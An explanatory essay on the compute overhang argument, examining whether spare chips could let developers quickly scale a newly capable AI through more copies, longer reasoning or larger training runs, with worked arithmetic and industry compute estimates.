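# Why cheap compute could let a capable AI be scaled into a far more capable one quickly

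## The argument and the terms it uses

According to the compute overhang argument, AI could improve very quickly just after someone builds a very capable system. AI developers own or rent enormous numbers of computer chips, and one running AI system uses only a small part of them. If a new system works as well as a skilled engineer, its developer may be able to use many of the other chips at once to run thousands of copies, run them faster, let them think for longer, or train a bigger successor. Proponents conclude that AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks or months, because the chips and data centres, which take a long time to build, would already exist.

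Anders Sandberg set out a version of this argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk that he and Carl Shulman had given. They reasoned that if software is the obstacle to human-level AI, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas, so by the time they find them there will be far more hardware than one AI needs. Sandberg called this surplus "hardware overhang". "Compute overhang" is now more common, but people use it in several senses, and the forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* advises writers to define the phrase or avoid it. A plainer term is "spare compute", meaning the compute that a developer could give a new system soon after it exists, beyond what one copy needs.

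### Training a model and running it

Compute means computing power, or the calculations done with it. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A language model uses compute at two stages, and the argument depends on the difference between them.

The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. During training, software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads or writes, roughly three quarters of an English word.) The software repeats this trillions of times. The first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the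 *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. All of this is training compute, which the developer uses once per model.

Running a trained model is called inference, and each run uses inference compute. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, the approximation that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues use in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, a common rule of thumb for models that use all their weights on every token. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating each token afterwards takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The compute used for training would be enough to generate 30 trillion tokens, three times as many as the model was trained on. A developer with enough compute to train the model therefore has enough to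 run it on a very large scale.

However, one copy can use varying amounts of inference compute. Reasoning systems write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and they do markedly better on hard mathematics and science questions when they have more compute for those steps. Extra inference compute can therefore improve answers as well as produce more of them.

A trained model is a file, so a developer can copy it by loading the same weights onto another set of chips. The copy starts with everything the original learned in training. Google DeepMind's Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list this "lossless replication" among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. They point out that a developer can also copy what a system has learned on the job, and can halt the system and resume it later. Each new human engineer, by contrast,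 takes a couple of decades to raise and educate. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but each copy needs chips for every hour it works, so the stock of chips limits how many copies can work at once.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Better methods can substitute for more chips. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute an algorithm needs to reach a given level of performance. If a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP of training to reach a certain exam score, and a year later a model trained with better methods needs only a quarter of that, algorithmic efficiency in training has risen fourfold.

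The same idea applies to running a model, but the consequences differ from those of training one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through both cases. More efficient inference lets a developer run more copies of the system it already has, while more efficient training lets it produce a more capable system on the same chips. A headline such as "AI became three times more efficient" could refer to either.

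Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. In his 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gives the example that one FLOP spent on training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. If so, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 amounts to 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, measured in 2020 terms. If the developer then doubles its chips and triples its algorithmic efficiency, effective compute goes up sixfold.

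The multiplication is a simplification that can mislead, because it assumes that an improvement is worth the same factor at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found this to be false for some of the most important improvements. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and a 26-fold advantage at thirty times that scale. So part of the gain that seems to come from better software may come from scaling up. Estimates of the yearly gain are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for training, with a range of 2 to 50.

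### The four premises

With these terms in hand, the argument is short:

1. When a capable system first exists, much more compute is available than one copy of it needs.
2. Developers can convert extra compute into extra capability at a useful rate.
3. The conversion takes weeks or months, not years.
4. Weaker predecessors had not already received the same boost.

If all of these hold, the developer will have a much stronger system soon after the new one appears, and the improvement will be sudden compared with earlier progress. The argument depends on every one of them, and each could be false for a different reason.

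Spare compute might not exist when the first powerful AI is built. *Hardware overhang*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, describes a case where the software arrives before the hardware to run it is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare for a while. If a single system fills its developer's whole data centre, the developer has no compute left there to run more copies.

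Most of the disagreement is about conversion. Extra chips turn into extra copies almost automatically, but whether they also turn into extra capability may depend on whether they are used to run more copies, let each copy think longer or train a larger model. Genewein and colleagues note that running more instances of a system does not make the individual model more intelligent, though an organisation made up of many instances might be collectively much more capable.

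How quickly an AI can be scaled up depends on the method. Loading existing weights onto existing chips is quick. Training a successor is slower. According to Chan and colleagues, current frontier training runs can take three months or more, which still fits within "months" if the first attempt works. Manufacturing new hardware and building facilities for it take years, so the argument concerns compute that already exists, or very nearly does.

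The premise about predecessors is the easiest to overlook. Developers do not leave chips idle while they wait for a breakthrough. If they were already running thousands of copies of last year's weaker model, and letting each think for as long as was useful, the new model replaces the old one in the same setup. The improvement is then the difference between the two models.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100,000 chips, and its new system needs 10 of them to do the work of one engineer at an engineer's pace. The developer can therefore run 10,000 copies. A few weeks later, its programmers find a way to run the system on 5 chips with no loss of quality, so the same chips now support 20,000 copies. The developer has doubled its effective compute for running this system without buying more chips.

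These numbers are upper limits, reached only if every chip runs the new system. A real developer also needs chips for paying customers, experiments and other training runs. If those uses take 60,000 of the chips, the first count falls to 4,000 copies and the second to 8,000.

More importantly, running more copies doesn't make any of them more capable, because they all have the same weights and the same blind spots. Repeated attempts will solve some problems that a single attempt misses, but a problem that needs an idea outside the system's range may stay unsolved however many copies work on it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard economic model of research adds up workers as if they were interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led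 the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which Tadepalli reasonably finds implausible. Sandberg raised the related concern that 10,000 people researching for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people researching the same thing for ten, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

The headcount still has some value. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with only a tenth of today's human researchers. If so, adding to the workforce should help at least somewhat. How much it helps depends on how well the work divides up, which the figure of 20,000 doesn't measure.

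The developer could use the same chips in other ways. It could run 1,000 copies on 100 chips each and have every copy work through a problem at greater length, or try several approaches and keep the best. Ten times the chips would not necessarily make one copy ten times as fast, since each step of its reasoning has to wait for the step before. The developer could also train a successor. Suppose the original took 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 1.8 million chip-days. All 100,000 chips would provide 9 million chip-days in the same 90 days, five times as much training compute. The programmers' trick for halving the compute needed to run a copy may not reduce the compute needed for training. Chips being used to train a successor can't run copies at the same time.

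How much a new system adds depends on what the developer was running just before it. Suppose the developer already had 10,000 copies of an older system, each worth half an engineer. The new system then raises the total from 5,000 engineers' worth of work to 10,000. Doubling the total is a big change for any company, but far less than the ten-thousandfold increase that the division alone suggests. If instead the older system made too many mistakes to be used for engineering, and the chips were busy answering customers' questions, then all 10,000 engineers' worth of work is new.

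### A one-off gain, steady growth and self-improvement

Discussions of fast AI progress often fail to distinguish three processes that can each increase the amount of AI labour. A developer can use its spare compute, which is a one-time reallocation of chips it already has. It can add chips year after year. Its AI systems can also do AI research that makes them better or cheaper, which lets them do even more research.

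Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year and that investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these increase total computing nearly fourfold a year. This steady growth happens whether or not a capable system has just appeared, so it cannot by itself explain a sudden jump at that moment.

Self-improvement needs a stricter definition, because nearly every technology contributes a little to its own development (engineers design computer chips on computers). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, do not grow.

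The invented developer shows how differently the processes behave. Let it start cautiously, with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips on the new system and so 100 copies, and let each process run alone:

| Process | At launch | After 1 month | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer moves all its chips to the system | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The number of chips grows fourfold a year, and the system keeps its 1% share | 100 | 112 | 400 | 1,600 |
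| The copies' own research halves the running cost, first after 12 months and then after 9 more | 100 | 100 | 200 | 400 |

The sizes depend heavily on the assumptions, but the shapes are general. Reallocation produces one jump and then a plateau, while growth in chips produces a steady climb. Self-improvement starts slowly, then speeds up if each halving takes less time than the one before, or slows if each takes more. If every halving kept taking three quarters as long as the one before, the bottom row would pass 10,000 copies after about three and a half years and keep accelerating.

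The compute overhang argument requires only that chips be reallocated. Human managers could decide to move them and human engineers could carry out the move, so the argument does not require an AI system to do any AI research. Objections to self-improvement, such as the claim that new ideas in AI get harder and harder to find, therefore do not refute it. Likewise, evidence that there will be little spare compute does not show that self-improvement will stall.

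A one-off gain is easy to confuse with self-sustaining acceleration, because both can make progress speed up. If a developer moves half its chips from customers to AI research and its research then runs twice as fast for six months, that is not evidence of self-sustaining acceleration as Cunningham and colleagues define it, because an input to the research increased. Tadepalli makes the same distinction in his model. He holds physical compute and human staff fixed and asks whether the rate of progress keeps rising as the technology improves or, as with a one-off gain, rises only for a time.

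The processes can also build on one another. If the developer sets its 10,000 copies to AI research, this reallocation means any feedback loop starts with a much larger workforce. If the number of chips then quadruples and the compute needed to run each copy halves, the developer can run 80,000 copies.

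## What spare compute is, and when there would be any

The invented developer had 100,000 chips and a system that needed only 10 of them. Premise 1 is that real developers will be in a similar position when a capable system first exists, with far more compute available than one copy needs. Whether that is likely depends on what had been limiting AI progress until then.

### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

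*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with an argument that several well-known AI researchers had made. ("Singularity" is a loose name for a period of explosively fast change driven by AI.) They argued that because hardware improves exponentially, cheap machines will exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, and programmers will probably work out the software within two decades after that. They concluded that human-level AI should arrive before 2060.

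Critics usually doubt that cheap hardware leads to working software, and Shulman and Sandberg thought this objection had some merit. According to Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Faster machines had helped with chess and computer vision, among other things, but better software often brought larger improvements. He wrote this in 2010, before developers began to get large and fairly predictable gains from training bigger models. Shulman and Sandberg therefore considered both the case where cheap hardware leads to working software and the case where it doesn't, and asked how much hardware would be available in each.

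If hardware is the last obstacle, researchers will build human-level AI as soon as anyone can afford a big enough machine, and that machine will be among the largest in the world. Sandberg's examples were the future counterparts of Google's servers and of Sequoia, an American supercomputer. The project will have hardly any computing power left to run a second copy. It will have to wait for more or cheaper hardware, so AI labour after the breakthrough will grow as hardware does.

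If software is the last obstacle, it arrives years after hardware has become good enough for a human-level AI, and a budget that would once have paid for one copy pays for many. If computing per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same budget buys about 58 copies after ten years and about 3,300 after twenty. The project could also use the surplus to run fewer copies faster, or a bigger version.

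This links when human-level AI arrives to how suddenly it arrives. Optimists about software should expect it early, with growth that at first only keeps pace with hardware, while pessimists should expect it late and very sudden. Sandberg worried most about the late case, because society would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AI docile, and the front-runners would have reason to compromise on safety. He raised the idea of slowing Moore's law, the long-running trend of cheaper and faster chips, but doubted anyone would want to.

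A late arrival could still be smooth, though Sandberg also wrote that it is hard to argue coherently for that combination, which seems too strong. Hardware might stop getting cheaper before the software is ready, or researchers might use the extra hardware as it comes. The second is closer to what has happened. When a method works better with more compute, developers use each new generation of chips to build larger models instead of waiting for a breakthrough. A human-level system would then arrive near the limit of what the hardware allows, however long it took.

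### Bostrom and the AI Impacts definition

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "hardware overhang" to mean that when someone creates human-level software, enough computing power may already exist to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. According to a reply to *Taboo "compute overhang"*, he was discussing how abruptly AI might go from human level to far beyond it. Extra hardware mattered to that question because a project could buy it without having any new ideas.

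Bostrom wrote that a system that ran on a personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, but one that needed a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale. He accepted that the first human-level AI might come from a large project with costly supercomputers, after Moore's law had run out, which was one reason he did not rule out a slow transition. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, described a more dramatic case, in which the algorithms prove "fiendishly difficult" while hardware keeps doubling. The number of AIs could then quickly exceed the number of people, and each might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind.

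In 2018 AI Impacts defined a hardware overhang, much as Bostrom had, as a situation in which people can divert large quantities of computing hardware to running powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists. The hardware need not be idle. A chip that ranks videos for a social network counts as part of the overhang if its owner could quickly switch it to the new system. The amount of spare compute therefore depends partly on who owns the chips and what it would take to get their owners to switch.

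### Four things people mean by it

In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, Zach Stein-Perlman says he asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept was useless unless the methods are specified, because with arbitrarily good methods very little hardware would be enough. He also pointed out that forecasters need to know how much hardware a lab uses and how much it could use, which they can't learn from the world total. Commenters supplied several more meanings. The ones that matter for premise 1 fall into four groups.

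The original meaning is leftover hardware, the surplus in Shulman and Sandberg's late scenario.

In a newer sense, spare compute is the training cluster that becomes free when training ends. The pseudonymous devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, argued that training a language model takes so much more compute than running it that the training cluster could then run about a million copies. This surplus doesn't require software to lag behind hardware, and it appears even if the developer used every chip it had for training.

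The mismatch also tends to grow as models get bigger. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) explained that a developer who triples the number of weights usually triples the training text too, so training takes nine times as much compute. Generating a token takes only three times as much, so the ratio of training compute to running compute triples.

However, the developer has to keep the chips after training. If it rents a cluster for three months and spends its whole budget on the training run, it can't afford to run the model afterwards. This is probably a small problem if the system works, because investors who paid for a speculative training run would have strong reason to pay as much again once it had succeeded.

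Stein-Perlman preferred a third meaning. He suggested that there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. In *Cruxes for overhang* he proposed measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. This is the usual meaning in debates about pausing AI, where people worry that developers would make a sudden leap when a pause ended. It concerns how strong the next model could be, regardless of how many copies of the present one the developer can run.

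He was unsure how far developers could go, and thought the truth lay somewhere between two extremes, without saying where. At one extreme, developers can efficiently turn money into training compute, and training compute alone determines capability. At the other, spending more on a run much larger than any before it gains almost nothing. One reason for doubt is that developers learn by doing, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier.

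Finally, some people mean the gap between the first algorithm that works and a much better one. A reply to *Taboo “compute overhang”* divides this into two cases, before and after AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities). There is a "pre-AGI" overhang if someone could find an algorithm that reaches AGI before training runs have grown to the largest size that developers could soon manage. The "post-AGI" overhang is the extra intelligence that a more efficient design would get out of the same compute the first AGI uses.

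Such gaps can be very large. Between 1988 and 2003, the time needed to solve one benchmark problem in production planning fell by a factor of 43 million. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Anyone who used the algorithms of 1988 to estimate what that year's computers could do would have guessed far too low. Nobody could have measured the gap at the time, because the better algorithms did not exist yet, so this kind of gap is much harder to measure than the number of chips.

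### A system that fills a data centre

Compute can be spare in one of these senses but not in another, and one such case makes premise 1 harder to defend. The same developer has 100,000 chips in one data centre and trained its system on 20,000 of them for 90 days. Suppose that the system needs all 100,000 chips, instead of 10, to work at an engineer's pace.

| Meaning of "overhang" | One copy needs 10 chips | One copy needs 100,000 chips |
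|---|---|---|
| Leftover hardware | 99,990 chips beyond the first copy | None |
| Freed training cluster | 2,000 copies on the 20,000 chips | Less than one copy |
| Room for a larger training run | 5 times the training compute | 5 times the training compute |
| A better algorithm that halves the running cost | 20,000 copies instead of 10,000 | 2 copies instead of 1 |

The company no longer has leftover hardware. Other companies' chips count as spare under the AI Impacts definition if their owners could divert them. But *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that renting one AI chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At that price, the 100,000 chips for a second copy would cost $150,000 to $300,000 an hour. Nobody would pay that for the work of one more engineer, so the chips would stay with their present users.

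Needing a full data centre for each copy is an extreme case, but a milder version is quite plausible. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers what happens if developers improve their systems mainly by using more inference compute for each task. If that compute rises a hundredfold, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. The first human-level systems might even cost more than the people whose work they match. Ord sees an advantage in this, because researchers could study such systems and show them to world leaders before they were cheap enough to transform society.

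The freed training cluster does even worse in the table, since the 20,000 chips that trained the system could run it at a fifth of an engineer's pace at best. Training has taken far more compute than running a copy for language models as developers have built them so far, but running a copy can take more compute than training if the system thinks for long enough about each problem.

The room for a larger training run is the same in both columns, because it has nothing to do with how much compute a copy needs. A larger run could also bring that need down. Ord offers a rule of thumb for the trade-off between inference and pre-training, the first and largest stage of training:

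$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{pre-training orders} + 0.7 \times \text{inference orders}$$

Under this rule, ten times as much inference compute helps about as much as five times as much pre-training. So with five times the pre-training, the developer can match the old system's performance using about a tenth of the inference compute (5 to the power 1/0.7 is about 10). After another 90 days, its data centre could run ten copies instead of one. Estimates of the exchange rate range from 0.5 to 1, which would give 25 to 5 copies, and a rule based on current models may not hold for a much stronger one.

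Halving the compute needed to run the system gets the developer only one extra copy. If the first system is very wasteful, though, a later algorithm might cut the compute needed a hundredfold, and the data centre could then run 100 copies. So a first system that needs a lot of compute may leave more room for better algorithms, provided that it needs so much because its methods are inefficient and not because the work is difficult. Leftover chips are available on the first day, but a better algorithm may take a month or ten years to discover, so predicting this kind of overhang requires predicting research progress.

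### Spare compute in today's industry

Today's leading AI developers do not have large stocks of unused chips. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

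In 2026, AI developers seem to be limited more by how much computing capacity they can find than by how much money they can raise, although people often say they spend close to what they can raise. Hutcheson (2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry could not meet full demand even with record capital spending. By October, Anthropic was struggling to get enough computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026).

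All this looks much more like Shulman and Sandberg's early, gradual scenario than their late, sharp one. Developers found uses for hardware as it arrived, many of them in AI, so it did not sit unused while researchers looked for a missing idea. If this industry produces human-level AI, its makers will already be among the world's largest users of compute.

Much of the world's AI hardware is still outside the leading labs. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison) at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of around 16 million were in working use worldwide, though this depends on how long new chips take to install. On those figures, the five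 labs used about 38% of the total. The other chips run recommender systems, smaller developers' models and cloud customers' programs, among other things.

A lab with a breakthrough could try to rent some of these chips, but it would have to outbid the companies using them, and by May 2026 the hourly price of renting an AI chip had already risen about 30% that year. Bostrom assumed that in the short term twice the funding would buy twice the computers. That assumption is reasonable for a small project, but much less so for OpenAI, which already uses about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Even if OpenAI took over every AI chip in operation, its compute would rise only about ninefold.

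This headroom may not last either. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year, while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, which would make leftover hardware an even weaker basis for premise 1.

Developers have room for a larger training run because they use most of their research compute for other things. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

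OpenAI's research compute bill of about $5 billion was some ten times the roughly $500 million that the year's final training runs cost between them, but it covered a whole year. If OpenAI had spent the money evenly, three months of that compute would have cost $1.25 billion, or 2.5 times as much as those final runs. That would have been enough to make a single $100 million run about twelve times larger. Final runs also keep chips busier than experiments do, so the same money would buy somewhat more calculation. However, developers use experiments to find out what to do in a large run, and a developer that stopped them all for three months would know less when it planned the next one.

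Heavy spending also doesn't rule out a better algorithm. A developer may own every chip it can buy and still use them inefficiently, and the more chips it has, the more it gains from an improvement. Only the "pre-AGI" overhang shrinks as spending rises, because it exists only when the largest training runs are well below the size developers could soon manage.

Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning most needs updating on the training cluster, which is free for other uses once training ends. They expected that if hardware was the last obstacle to building an AI, little computing power would be left to run more copies. That follows if building an AI and running it take about the same amount of hardware. With today's language models, developers reach the hardware limit in training. A developer may need nearly all its chips to train a system and then be able to run a great many copies of it on those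 same chips.

Developers also use a large part of their compute for research and development rather than for serving customers. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving users of its Claude models, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At OpenAI the split in 2025 was roughly even, according to Epoch AI. Managers could move research chips to a new system without outbidding anyone or cutting off customers, but they would have to give up the experiments those chips were running. The number of copies of the system they could run on those chips depends on how much compute each copy needs.

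## How many copies of a new system could run at once

A developer can use the amount of text it trained a system on and the time the training took to estimate how many copies its training cluster could run at once. The size of the model doesn't affect the estimate.

Suppose a model has N weights, and the developer trains it on D tokens in T seconds. At the usual 6 FLOP per weight per token, the cluster has to do 6ND/T FLOP every second. Generating a token takes 2N. If the chips are as efficient at running the model as at training it, the cluster can afterwards generate

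$$\frac{6ND/T}{2N} = \frac{3D}{T} \text{ tokens per second.}$$

N cancels because doubling the number of weights doubles both the compute needed to run the model and the computing power the developer needs to train it in the same time. The 3 remains because, during training, the software also works backwards through the model after each prediction, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction itself.

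Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. If a developer trains a model on that much text in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), its cluster processes about 1.9 million tokens per second. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so the same cluster can then generate about 5.8 million tokens per second. That is enough to run about 145,000 copies at once at 40 tokens per second each. Each copy would write about 30 words per second, roughly six times as fast as people usually read.

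The developer can run 145,000 copies with fewer than 145,000 sets of the weights, because each set can produce many streams of text at once and each stream counts as a copy here. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, a few dozen chips are enough to hold and run a frontier model. A cluster with room for 1,000 sets would need about 145 streams from each.

### Estimates for real clusters

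Devrandom's *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* estimates about a million copies, which seems to contradict this. It takes the 24,000 chips on which Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, assumes that each could generate 2,000 tokens per second, and divides the total by 40 tokens per second per copy. The result is 1.2 million copies, eight times as many as above, for the same amount of training text and the same speed.

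The difference comes from the length of the training run. Those chips could generate 48 million tokens per second, and setting 3D/T equal to 48 million gives a run of about 11 days. The run was this short because the cluster was far bigger than the model needed. Meta was still training a 400-billion-weight model at the time. If that model also used 15 trillion tokens, the same chips would have needed about two months to train it and could then have run about 210,000 copies. Developers usually spend months training their largest models, so the lower figure is a better guide to how many copies of a new frontier system could run at once.

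Tom Davidson had used the same method for GPT-4 on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023. He started from an outside estimate that training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumed it lasted four months. On those figures, the training cluster could process about 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 tasks at once at 10 tokens per second each, or 75,000 at 40. He expected each of the next two generations to have ten times the weights and ten times the training text of the one before, which would allow millions of parallel tasks and then tens of millions.

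Developers can also get more copies by making the model smaller. If they halve the number of weights and double the training text, training takes the same compute, but the same cluster can run twice as many copies. The smaller model may be somewhat less capable than one with the best balance of size and training text.

In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023), Lukas Finnveden estimated how many copies the world could run of the largest model it could train. He assumed that the world's AI hardware could perform 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second and that a quarter of it trained a single model for a year. With 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that was then standard, the model would have about 11 trillion weights. The same hardware could then generate about 23 million tokens per second from the model, enough for roughly 500,000 copies running at 50 tokens per second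 each.

Finnveden meant this as a rough lower bound, because the same chips could run more copies of a smaller model, which would take less compute per token. However, he thought a quarter of the world's hardware was probably too much to assume, since many chips lack the memory for a model that large. With four times the hardware, the largest model that could be trained has twice as many weights, so the chips could run only twice as many copies of it. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in use at the end of 2025. Together they can do about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP per second, four times his total, which raises the bound to about 46 million tokens per second.

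### From tokens to researchers

Converting a cluster's output into a number of researchers requires knowing how many tokens amount to a day's research, which is much harder to estimate than how many tokens the cluster can generate. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. They take 5 × 10⁵ tokens as a researcher's working day, because models wrote that much on average in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers. They allow for the second figure to be wrong by about a factor of ten in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

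At the same rate of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, the cluster that trained a model in 90 days could run 145,000 copies and do the work of about a million researchers. Each copy writes 40 tokens per second around the clock, so it does nearly seven researcher-days of work every 24 hours. OpenAI's total is 20 times higher because its inference chips can generate about 116 million tokens per second, compared with the cluster's 5.8 million.

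The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which estimates OpenAI's daily output in two ways. The first uses computing capacity. OpenAI seemed to have about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for some 10²⁵ FLOP a day, and GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second uses ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus some extra for other software that uses the model, the total is about 20 trillion tokens. This falls within the first estimate's range, which is encouraging, and Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

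Epoch AI also converted tokens into workers in two ways, and the results agree much less closely. People think at about 380 words per minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would equal only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

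These estimates count workers only for tasks that the models can already do. Epoch AI did not mean that OpenAI could fill 7 million jobs. GPT-5 could not do many things that employees do, however many tokens it used. The 500,000-token figure in Chan and colleagues' calculation has a similar weakness. It measures how much models wrote during a run of up to eight hours, and a model that makes no progress in that time also writes a lot of tokens. A system that could do a good researcher's work might need far fewer tokens, or far more.

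Even 2 million copies would be an enormous workforce for a company that now employs at most thousands of researchers, though how much they could achieve depends on how well the work can be divided among them.

### What the simple formula leaves out

Chips are usually less efficient at running a model than at training it, but the formula assumes they are equally efficient at both. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's inference chips achieve 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, while *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes about 35% for pre-training. With those figures, the number of copies falls from 145,000 to between about 21,000 and 124,000.

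The main reason is memory. During training, the chips can work on many tokens of a text in parallel. When a model is writing, it has to produce each token before starting the next, and the chips must fetch the weights from memory every time, so they spend much of their time waiting for data. Developers reduce this waste by serving many streams together, so that a single fetch of the weights produces one token for each stream.

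Each stream also needs its own memory for the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all the text so far, which the chips have to read for every new token. As a copy works through a long document or a large codebase, its cache grows, and so does the arithmetic needed to relate each new token to everything before it. The rule of 2 FLOP per weight doesn't account for the cache or this extra arithmetic.

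Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the effect for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with public weights, running on all the world's newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025:

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Output falls 40-fold from the top row to the bottom. Much of the drop comes from the processing of what the model reads, not from memory. For every 1,000 tokens it writes, the model processes 9,000 in the shortest case and 129,000 in the longest, which alone would cut output by a factor of 14. The rest of the drop comes from the larger cache and the extra arithmetic. The 5.8 million tokens per second in the first example also include tokens read. If copies read eight tokens for each one they write, they write only about 640,000 tokens per second.

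The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for AI agents, which work on a task over many steps. Epoch AI modelled each request as starting from scratch, but an agent adds a little to the same text at every step. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* explains that the chips can then retrieve most of the earlier results from the cache instead of recomputing them, provided that the developer can store them and move them quickly between machines.

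Limited memory also means a developer must choose between running many copies and running fast ones. Dean considers a model with 10 trillion weights running on 1,000 chips, each with about as much computing power as 100 H100s. He expected a leading developer to have chips of this kind in 2027. If every chip holds one set of the weights and the developer fills most of the remaining memory with caches, the chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If the developer instead spreads each set of weights over 10 chips and runs only 10 copies on each set, the chips can run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is 30 times faster, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million.

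So the number of copies means little without the speed of each copy. When Finnveden wrote his post, large models typically ran at 30 to 40 tokens per second, and a later reviewer of the post reported that 100 had become common. At 100 tokens per second, the cluster in the first example would run 58,000 copies but do the same total amount of work.

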